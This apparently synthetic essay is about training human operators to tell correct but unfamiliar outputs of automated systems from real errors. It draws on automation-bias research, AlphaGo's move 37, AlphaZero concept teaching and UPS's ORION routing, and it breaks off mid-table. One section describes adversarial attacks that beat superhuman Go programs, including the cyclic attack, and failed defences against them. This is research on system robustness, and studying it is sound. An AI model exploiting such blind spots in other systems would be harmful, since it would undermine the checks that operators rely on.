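# Training human operators to recognise correct output from autonomous systems that behave in unfamiliar ways

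## What counts as a correct output, and the two ways to misjudge it

An operator is a person who uses, supervises or can overrule an automated system at work. Air traffic controllers, delivery drivers, missile crews and intensive-care doctors are all operators for part of their working day. Many use a decision aid, a system that recommends an action the person may accept or reject. Organisations usually keep an operator as a safeguard, assuming that person will notice when the machine is wrong. This assumption becomes doubtful when the system reaches good answers by methods no trained person would use, because such an answer can look exactly like a fault.

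Suppose an engineer in the control room of an electricity grid sees one line close to overload, and the decision aid recommends switching off a different, healthy line. The recommendation may be right, even though it looks backwards to most people because it leaves less capacity in service. Switching off a line changes the flow on the others, so the line close to overload may carry less afterwards. But the recommendation may also come from a faulty sensor, and the engineer has perhaps two minutes to decide whether it is correct.

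### Correct, familiar and well explained

An output is correct when it meets the task's goals and stays within its limits, whatever method produced it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) make the same point in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, a survey of ways to help people trust autonomous systems appropriately. They use the idea of a user's "intent frame", which consists of the goals, plans, constraints and values that the user hands over with the task. A system does its job to the extent that it satisfies that frame, regardless of how it does so. A valid but unfamiliar output satisfies the frame even though trained people would not have produced it.

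An output is familiar when it resembles what a competent colleague would have done. Familiarity is decent evidence of correctness as long as the machine works roughly as people do, and poor evidence otherwise. Go professionals, for example, at first thought move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016, was a mistake. What people regard as normal also affects how they judge a machine's real errors. People judge an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a human. In two studies with 1,199 participants, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) examined the role of convention in this, reported in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*.

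An output is well explained when the operator can follow the reasons for it. Such an explanation helps the operator judge the output, but it can also mislead. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, lists three kinds of information that support trust: performance (what the system has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). On process, it says that operators tend to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand and that "seem capable" of reaching the goal. Operators can therefore trust a system that seems capable but is not.

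Mathematics has clear examples in which explanation and correctness do not go together. In 2013, Harald Helfgott set out a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts, the first version had problems, the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a computer check confirmed it only in November 2026. Until then, readers had a full explanation but could not be certain it was correct. By contrast, the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, is correct even though no single person had fully understood it.

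Making explanation the test also has a practical drawback. People who delegate a task to avoid complicated reasoning would take that work back on if they had to follow all of the machine's reasoning. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that a supervisor should worry less about exactly how the system works and more about whether it can do what the supervisor intends.

### Ways of settling correctness

The quickest method is to check an output against stated limits. The grid engineer can calculate whether any line would exceed its rating after the switch. This check catches every violation of a written limit but misses dangers nobody wrote a limit for, such as switching on a line that everyone assumed would stay off while a repair crew works beside it. It also doesn't distinguish a good option from one that is merely allowed. For the whole system, engineers collect structured evidence that it behaves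 according to specifications fixed in advance. Israelsen and Ahmed call this "hard assurance" and observe that it is useful for certification but often means little to users and seldom helps them adjust their trust while they work. They add that it is rarely obvious whether new data fit the designers' assumptions.

A formal or mechanical check, where available, is much stronger. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies each elementary step. The aim, in Quanta Magazine's words, is "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps also matches it under smooth ones. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, and Lean verified a proof that one exists.

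GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers only part of the work in OpenAI's six papers. The proof establishes the single counterexample, by a method that counts objects called monopoles. It does not cover the papers' wider results, including that infinitely many such spheres exist, or the lead paper's own argument, which instead uses a theory called Khovanov homology. The mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop the programme behind that argument. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted to see it used but remarked, half joking, that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!"

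A mechanical check does not cover the step where people translate their question into formal terms. According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement means what its readers think it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Even in mathematics, many results come without formal proofs. Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, had them, according to Quanta Magazine. A grid engineer, a doctor or a commander can rarely state the whole task in a form that a program could verify, and certainly not in two minutes.

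Most workplaces therefore rely on the record of outcomes. If nine in ten of the aid's recommendations have turned out well, that is a reason to follow the next one. But the record is an average, and the operator has to judge a single case. Unusual cases make up a small part of the record, so a good average can hide poor results in the cases where the operator is in doubt. A sound decision can also end badly through bad luck. And when operators reject the aid's advice, the record can't show how the recommended action would have turned out.

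That leaves the judgement of other experts, who can notice an unwritten limit or a purpose that the system's designers forgot. But they share the operator's training, so their opinion will often repeat the operator's. Agreement among experts is also a lower standard than it appears. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while turning the classification of finite simple groups into computer-checkable form. The problem is more serious in forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human forecasters. In such a field, an expert's disagreement with an output is weak evidence that the output is wrong.

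### Wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance

Whatever method eventually settles the matter, the operator usually has to act first. Four things can happen.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Justified acceptance | Wrongful rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | Wrongful acceptance | Justified rejection |

An operator who correctly rejects an output must still find a better action. Wrongful acceptances are easier for investigators to study than wrongful rejections because they tend to end in visible failures. A wrongful rejection often produces only a slightly worse result, and the operator may go on believing that the machine was at fault.

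Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to wrongful acceptance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide its effects into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Lee and See describe a case of omission in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. The Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made errors of commission.

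People can show this bias even when a system's output is strange. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system's figures implied that hundreds of people running local post offices were stealing, and those in charge accepted this extraordinary result despite substantial evidence against it.

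Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues named it and looked for a cause in five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a measure of later success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

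The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how close they had come. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten paid forecasts, which earned a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts were more accurate. They had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, against 0.16 for the participants', and would have earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38.

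People who had seen the model at work chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had watched it do better than they did. The result was the same when participants chose between the model and another person, and in a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where human forecasters made nearly twice the model's error. In one of the two runs of that task, the effect among people who had seen the model do better was not statistically significant. The reason may be lower confidence in the model, which in the first study averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

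It is unclear how far this applies to operators. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and they made one choice for a whole batch, whereas operators decide case by case. Professional skill may make the problem worse. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more expertise relied less on the algorithm and performed worse as a result.

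Later research suggests that the tendency is less general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argued that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 participants, and found a small average aversion (a standardised difference of −0.21) that varied with the setting and with what researchers called the system. Another analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people favour AI when they consider it more capable than a human and the task needs no personal touch. Many operators' tasks meet those conditions. However, *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people became less willing to use a recognisably better algorithm when the decision was especially important, as operators' decisions often are.

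In four experiments reported in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people avoided an algorithm more after mistakes that even non-experts confidently recognise than after mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Participants reacted in much the same way to human advisers. In one of the experiments, giving participants more expertise weakened the effect. The experiments tested real mistakes, but an operator who is sure that a valid but unfamiliar output is a blatant mistake has the same reason to avoid the system. One such misjudgement could then make the operator distrust the system in ordinary cases too.

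### Calibrated trust and mental models

The usual remedy for both errors is calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, so it can differ from trust. For instance, an operator may trust the system but have no time to engage it.

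Calibration on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts the system about the same whether it is working at its best or close to failure. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. The grid engineer might rightly trust the aid's flow calculations but doubt them on a day when sensors are failing.

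A person's general level of trust is a poor guide to how well they will judge a system's output. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Self-reported trust can also mislead. Israelsen and Ahmed cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance raised users' reported trust, but their reliance on the system did not rise with it. Israelsen and Ahmed recommend calibrating behaviour, which an observer can measure. A trainer who follows that advice would count the outputs operators accept and reject, and give less weight to questionnaires.

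To know when to trust a system, an operator needs a mental model of what it does, how it does it, and where it fails. Experience alone is a poor way to build one. Kahn and colleagues review research on driver assistance in cars and report that people who learn a system only by using it can come to misunderstand or misuse it after a few trips. At least one study found that drivers who had started with a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. People who know a system from the inside can misuse it too. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted that while trying out the company's Autopilot in 2016 he missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. A mental model can also be too narrow. An operator who has learned only how the system usually reaches an answer will mistake any new method for a malfunction.

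### A worked example

In an example of 100 cases, the aid's output looks normal in 80 and strange in 20. The aid is right in 95% of the normal-looking cases and 70% of the strange-looking ones. Working alone, the operator is right in 60% of the strange-looking cases, whether or not the aid is right. The operator accepts everything that looks normal, which gives 0.95 × 80 = 76 correct results. The operator still needs a policy for the 20 strange-looking cases, of which the aid gets 14 right and 6 wrong.

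| Policy for strange outputs | Correct results in the 20 strange cases | Correct results in all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject all | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 88 |
| Accept all | 14 | 90 |
| Accept 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones | 11.2 + 1.68 + 2.52 = 15.4 | 91.4 |
| Accept all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones | 14 + 3.6 = 17.6 | 93.6 |

In the third row, the operator accepts 11.2 of the 14 correct outputs and rejects 2.8. The operator also accepts 1.8 of the 6 wrong outputs, which remain errors, and rejects 4.2. The operator's own answer replaces each rejected output and is right 60% of the time, which gives 1.68 right answers from the 2.8 rejected correct outputs and 2.52 from the 4.2 rejected wrong ones.

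A general formula shows what training can change. Let *h* be the share of correct strange outputs that the operator accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones. Accepting a correct output instead of rejecting it raises the chance of a good result from 0.6 to 1, and there are 14 of these. Accepting a wrong one lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0, and there are 6. The total is therefore

88 + (14 × 0.4)*h* − (6 × 0.6)*f* = 88 + 5.6*h* − 3.6*f*.

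An operator who cannot tell correct from wrong accepts both at the same rate, so *h* equals *f* and the total is 88 + 2*h*. Making that operator more trusting or more suspicious can only move the total between 88 and 90. An operator who discriminates slightly, accepting 60% of the correct strange outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, reaches 89.9, which is still marginally worse than accepting everything unchecked.

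These figures depend on the assumptions. If the operator alone were right in 75% of the strange cases, rejecting all the strange outputs would give 91 correct and would be better than accepting them all. If the operator tended to fail in the same cases as the aid, and was right in only 30% of the cases where the aid was wrong, perfect discrimination would give 91.8 instead of 93.6. The count also treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are in a missile battery or on a hospital ward. And 4 of the aid's 10 errors are in outputs that look normal, which this operator never checks.

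Even with these changes, an operator who accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate cannot outperform the better of the two blanket rules. To do better, training has to raise *h* without also raising *f*, which means teaching operators to tell a correct but strange output from a wrong one.

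## Go and chess: strong moves that experts first took for mistakes

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. One of its moves in the second game has become the standard example of a valid but unfamiliar output.

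### Move 37

AlphaGo played the 37th move of the game on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They seldom play one so far from the edge, because the opponent can reply along the fourth line and take a wide strip of territory. One commentator called AlphaGo's choice a "totally unthinkable move".

Fan Hui, the European champion, was judging the match. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, quotes his first reaction: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." After about ten seconds, Fan saw how the new stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) quotes him calling the move "not a human move" and, repeatedly, beautiful. Fan knew the program unusually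 well, having lost 5–0 to an earlier version in October 2015 and then advised its developers for months. That experience may explain why he changed his mind so quickly, though a single case can't show it.

Lee had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but after move 37 he called it creative. By contrast, when the computer Deep Blue outplayed the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1997, Kasparov was so surprised by its subtlety that he accused IBM of cheating. He maintained the charge for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

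General opinion of move 37 changed mainly because AlphaGo won the game. Some observers thought the position was balanced long after the move. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), says in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves after it was played, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But a win only shows that a player's moves were good enough taken together. AlphaGo might also have won with an ordinary 37th move, and people who know the result of a game easily find merit in the moves that led to it.

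AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. This figure measures how unfamiliar the move was, not its quality. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, so the average chance per move is 0.4%, and many blunders must have a chance far below that. After the match, Google reported the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game Lee won. AlphaGo chose its moves using a different estimate, the chance of winning.

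### Why strong programs choose strange moves

AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes as a "policy network" that selects moves and a "value network" that predicts the winner. The developers first trained the system on expert games, so it began with human habits. They then had it play against versions of itself many thousands of times and reinforced whatever won. A move that teachers warn against can survive this process if it leads to wins. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played itself 4.9 million times and then beat the original AlphaGo 100–0.

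People also tend to misunderstand AlphaGo's goal, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. In Simpson's example, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. Human players like a big lead, partly because it is satisfying and partly because it is usually a good sign that they will win. An observer who judges moves by the size of the lead will therefore see some of the program's best moves as careless. An operator who knows what a system maximises can avoid this error without understanding anything about neural networks.

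Chess shows similar differences. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) compared its choices with those of grandmasters. Human players learn rules of thumb for the opening, such as controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety. AlphaZero gave less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and activity, and it switched more readily between the two sides of the board. The researchers suggest that training partly explains these differences. AlphaZero learned against an equally strong opponent and had no incentive to finish quickly, whereas people often simplify a winning position to save energy, or complicate a drawn one in the hope that a human opponent will make a mistake.

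Such play is hard to explain in familiar terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different program, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested how well they could detect six human concepts, including control of the centre, in its network's activity. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but typically fell to 50–65% in the deep layers, which are closer to the choice of move. An explanation built from human concepts may therefore miss much of what produced the move.

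### How professionals learned from the programs

In 2017 an improved AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Developers had released the first program of this kind to the public that February, and professionals soon began to study with such programs.

Shin and colleagues measured the effect in a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, using more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They measured decision quality by having a superhuman program estimate the chance of winning after the human's move and after the move the program would have played. If those chances were 47% and 50%, the human's move was three percentage points worse. They measured novelty by checking whether a move had already been played in the same sequence in earlier games. Quality and novelty both rose after superhuman programs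 appeared. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, add that novel play was associated with better decisions in that period.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar rise in quality across 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the improvement passed half a percentage point within a year of the public release and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

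These are before-and-after comparisons, so something else that changed around 2017 could have contributed to the improvement. A separate study by Shin and colleagues is better evidence that the new programs caused it. Bilalić and colleagues describe the study as a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs. The army players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did, though the army players may also have had less time to practise.

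A program of the same kind that the players study scores the quality of their moves, so anyone who memorises the moves it rates highly will score well whether or not they understand them. If such programs misjudge the same positions, the scores for those positions will also be wrong.

Professionals copied a great deal. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied standard corner patterns, which they define as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. Players had refined these over centuries so that neither side comes out ahead. The pattern that became the most common after the release had almost never occurred before it, and soon reached 18.7% of play. The top four patterns had together made up 8–13% of play for about 15 years, then rose to 37%. The sum of the squared shares of all patterns, a standard index of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which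 is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. So professionals abandoned old patterns for new ones, as the rise in novelty suggests, but most of them moved to the same few.

The change was larger among the strongest players. By 2021 the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs' moves come without explanations, so players need great skill to work out why a move is good and how to continue after it. Another possible explanation is that top players spent more time memorising.

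Whether the players understood what they copied matters for training. In the discussion of *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, an essay on the website LessWrong, one participant argues that human play has improved only in the first 60 moves, where players can repeat what they have memorised. Another replies that the programs' ideas may be easier for people to grasp at that stage. Professionals train every day by replaying the suggestions of the program KataGo, but Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches KataGo's choice only a little over 37% of the time. Many of his other moves may be nearly as good.

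In chess the same technology seems to have had less effect. Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of those decisions had mostly risen steadily over four decades. The new neural-network programs had not yet had a significant effect on the best players, although the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had changed his style. Chess players had already trained with very strong older types of program for some 20 years, so they may have had less to gain from the new ones.

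### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Professionals had mostly learned by looking up individual positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched inside AlphaZero for ideas that human chess lacks and taught them to top players.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a concept vector, a list of weights *v* for those numbers. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, they compared two versions of it, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, and kept positions where the two disagreed on the best move.

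AlphaZero searches ahead from each position through many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with several inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for weights that would score the chosen line at least as high as the inferior one at every step:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every step *t*

*z*⁺(*t*) is the activations *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is those at the same point in an inferior line. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the weights that satisfy these conditions, the method picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most weights to zero and so keeps the concept simple. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

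This produced many candidates, including ideas people already knew and patterns that fitted only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

- **Teachability.** The researchers collected other positions that met the same conditions and so illustrated the concept. As a student they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept had to improve the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
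- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

The example positions for the surviving concepts became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. White can give up the queen several moves later and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6.

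Four of the world's best grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. The published scores are anonymous.

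| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. Together the four players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published rises and falls imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain is therefore less certain, though still unlikely to be pure chance.

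No control group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice may account for part of the gain. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but there were so few that one set could easily have been harder. They also acknowledge that the study phase may have primed players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with experts who search for such moves anyway, and call the study a proof of concept.

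The study's most important limitation for operators is that AlphaZero's move was the right answer in every puzzle. A player who learned only to pick the strangest plausible move would have improved on this test. In terms of the previous section's worked example, the study could show a rise in *h*, the share of correct strange outputs a person accepts, but could not measure *f*, the share of wrong ones they accept. Players also had to find a move, whereas an operator usually has to judge an output already on the screen.

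In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that players who had learned the concept still relied on familiar strategies when making their final decision. Training people to notice an unfamiliar option may therefore not be enough to make them act on it.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak play

Strange moves by a strong program can also be simple errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The attacker won without playing well in any ordinary sense. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes an early version that led KataGo to end the game too soon, as if it had already won. Even a middling human player could have countered the attacker's moves.

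A later version, the cyclic attack, exploited a mistake in KataGo's play on the board. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until the attacker captures all of it. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

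A spectator who had wrongly concluded from move 37 that every odd move by a strong program has hidden depth would have misjudged these games. They would have waited for a plan behind KataGo's failure to defend its stones, although a weaker player who saw it as neglect would have been right. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would not help them recognise the mistake, because positions of this kind hardly ever arise in normal play.

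KataGo's developers responded by training the program against the attack, and Wang and colleagues then examined that defence. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies: training on positions built by hand, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic one, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples but not the general danger.

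A more recent commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly says that developers can fix individual attacks, but people can still find new ones. Commenters there knew of nobody who used the attacks in ordinary games, so the danger to a Go player is small. An operator has more reason to worry if the system faces a hostile opponent, who can search for the rare situations in which it fails.

### Why games are the easy case

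Go and chess have almost every feature that makes unfamiliar output easy to check. The rules state the whole goal, and there are no unwritten limits for a program to break. Anyone who doubts a move can play the game out, try the alternative from the same position, or check it with a stronger program. Some Go endgames have exact solutions, and *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) uses them to compare KataGo with perfect play. Each game ends with a definite result, and a wrong judgement along the way can at worst lose that game.

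Nobody in Seoul had to decide whether to accept move 37, because the human assistant who placed AlphaGo's stones had no power to change its choices. The military commander whom Simpson imagines receiving an equally strange plan does have that power. An assistant who could overrule the program and shared Fan Hui's first reaction would have played an ordinary move instead.

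## UPS delivery routes: drivers and a routing program that broke their habits

Drivers at the American parcel company UPS can change what their program recommends, unlike AlphaGo's human assistant in Seoul. ORION, short for On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation, works out the order of a driver's stops for the day. UPS began the project in 2003, and by 2016 it had almost finished introducing ORION to its 55,000 drivers in the United States. Some of them had run their routes for 25 years and thought ORION's routes made no sense.

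### Why the routes looked illogical

A driver with five stops can visit them in 120 orders, and with 120 stops the number of orders has 199 digits. Nobody can compare them all, so UPS relied on fixed patterns. Holland, Levis and three colleagues, who all worked for UPS and helped to build its routing program, ORION, describe the old method in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017). From the 1970s, an engineer joined the streets of each area into one continuous path, called the base route, which served businesses early and stayed in use for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it and used their own judgement to adjust it to the day's parcels.

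ORION often sends drivers away from a street before they have finished it, which goes against most people's habit. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a 2016 demonstration in which the program sent a driver past several houses that had parcels due, to return later in the day. Jack Levis, who managed the project, explained that stopping there might have ruled out a more efficient choice or made another delivery late. He gave a similar example in a talk covered by Machine Learning Times' *How UPS Augments Its Drivers’ Intuition with Predictive Analytics*. Delivering to the house across the street might save a mile later on, but the optimised route, which skips it, saves three miles overall. The saving is harder for the driver to notice than the skipped house because it builds up in small amounts over the rest of the day.

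Drivers also had little chance to see the reasons. In 2016 their handheld computers showed only the sequence of stops, while planners had a map and estimated arrival times. A driver who wanted to know more had to check a kiosk in the depot before leaving.

### A first version that drivers could not use

The developers began with the standard mathematical problem of finding the cheapest order in which to visit every customer within any promised hours. A van leaves as soon as the last parcel is on board, which left too little time to compute an exact solution, so they wrote a heuristic, a procedure that quickly finds a good route without guaranteeing the best one. Laboratory tests indicated savings. The team then followed the recommended routes by car, simulating each delivery, and after several months concluded that UPS drivers could not use them. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12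 months to prove the idea worked or close the project.

Loaders fill the van's shelves roughly in the order of the base route, but the program did not account for this and produced a different pattern each day, so a driver would have had to hunt for parcels at the stops. Businesses expect deliveries early and collections at the end of the day, but the program scheduled some of their deliveries for late in the day, when the driver was due to collect. A regular pattern had also let drivers avoid passing a school as the children came out. The maps put some customers in the wrong place and gave wrong distances and travel times.

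These routes were cheap only because the program's formula left out much of what a delivery costs. They were wrong because they broke unwritten limits, and a driver would have been right to reject them. The difficulty for UPS was that drivers later objected to good routes in much the same words.

### Finding out what makes a route good

The team started again with one route from Lancaster, Pennsylvania. UPS had delivered parcels for about a century but had few rules that defined a good route, and its many guidelines were open to interpretation. The sustainability consultancy BSR interviewed UPS staff for its case study *Looking Under the Hood* (2016). According to the study, the developers first tried to follow the company's rules, and got a workable program only after re-examining what good drivers actually did.

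The mathematicians and industrial engineers on the team agreed that routes needed some consistency from day to day but could not define it, and their arguments stopped progress. They then built routes by hand, several for each day's deliveries, and spent months on a single route. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *At UPS, the Algorithm Is Increasingly the Driver* (Low, 2015), UPS's chief scientist asked Bob Santilli, a senior project manager, to describe a perfect route. Santilli came back several weeks later with a model plan, and the engineers extracted rules from it. The main idea from this work was to keep the base route as a preference that the program could override at a penalty.

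The team used past deliveries to find the range of places each customer usually held in the sequence, for example between third and tenth. The revised program looks for the order of stops with the lowest total of

Σ *c*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*i*, *j*) + Σ [ *w* · *W*(*k*) + *l*(*k*) · *L*(*k*) + *p*⁻(*k*) · *D*⁻(*k*) + *p*⁺(*k*) · *D*⁺(*k*) ]

The first sum is the total travel cost, where *c*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of serving customer *i* and driving on to customer *j*, and *x*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if *j* comes straight after *i* and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs over all customers. *W*(*k*) is the time the driver waits before serving customer *k*, and *L*(*k*) is how late the driver arrives. *D*⁻(*k*) and *D*⁺(*k*) are the number of places customer *k* comes before or after its usual range. The lowercase coefficients in front of these terms are the penalties per unit.

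A customer can therefore be served late or out of the usual order if the saving elsewhere is large enough. The team also penalised travel between stops where the driver would have to turn left or zigzag across a busy street, because both make accidents more likely. Planners can adjust the ranges, and at Christmas, when vans are very full, the route may have to follow the base route closely. The formula defines the problem ORION has to solve, but UPS keeps the details of its solution method secret.

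### Five stops on one road

Suppose a depot stands at one end of a straight road. Customer A is 4 miles along it, B is 1 mile, C is 10, D is 5 and E is 6. A and D are businesses, and the usual order is A, B, C, D, E, which serves each business before the house near it. That takes 4 + 3 + 9 + 5 + 1 + 6 = 28 miles, including the drive back. Driving costs $1 a mile, and nobody waits or is late. For simplicity, each customer's usual range is a single position in the order, and moving a customer costs *p* dollars per position.

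| Order | Miles | Places moved | Total if *p* = $0.50 | Total if *p* = $2 | Total if *p* = $4 |
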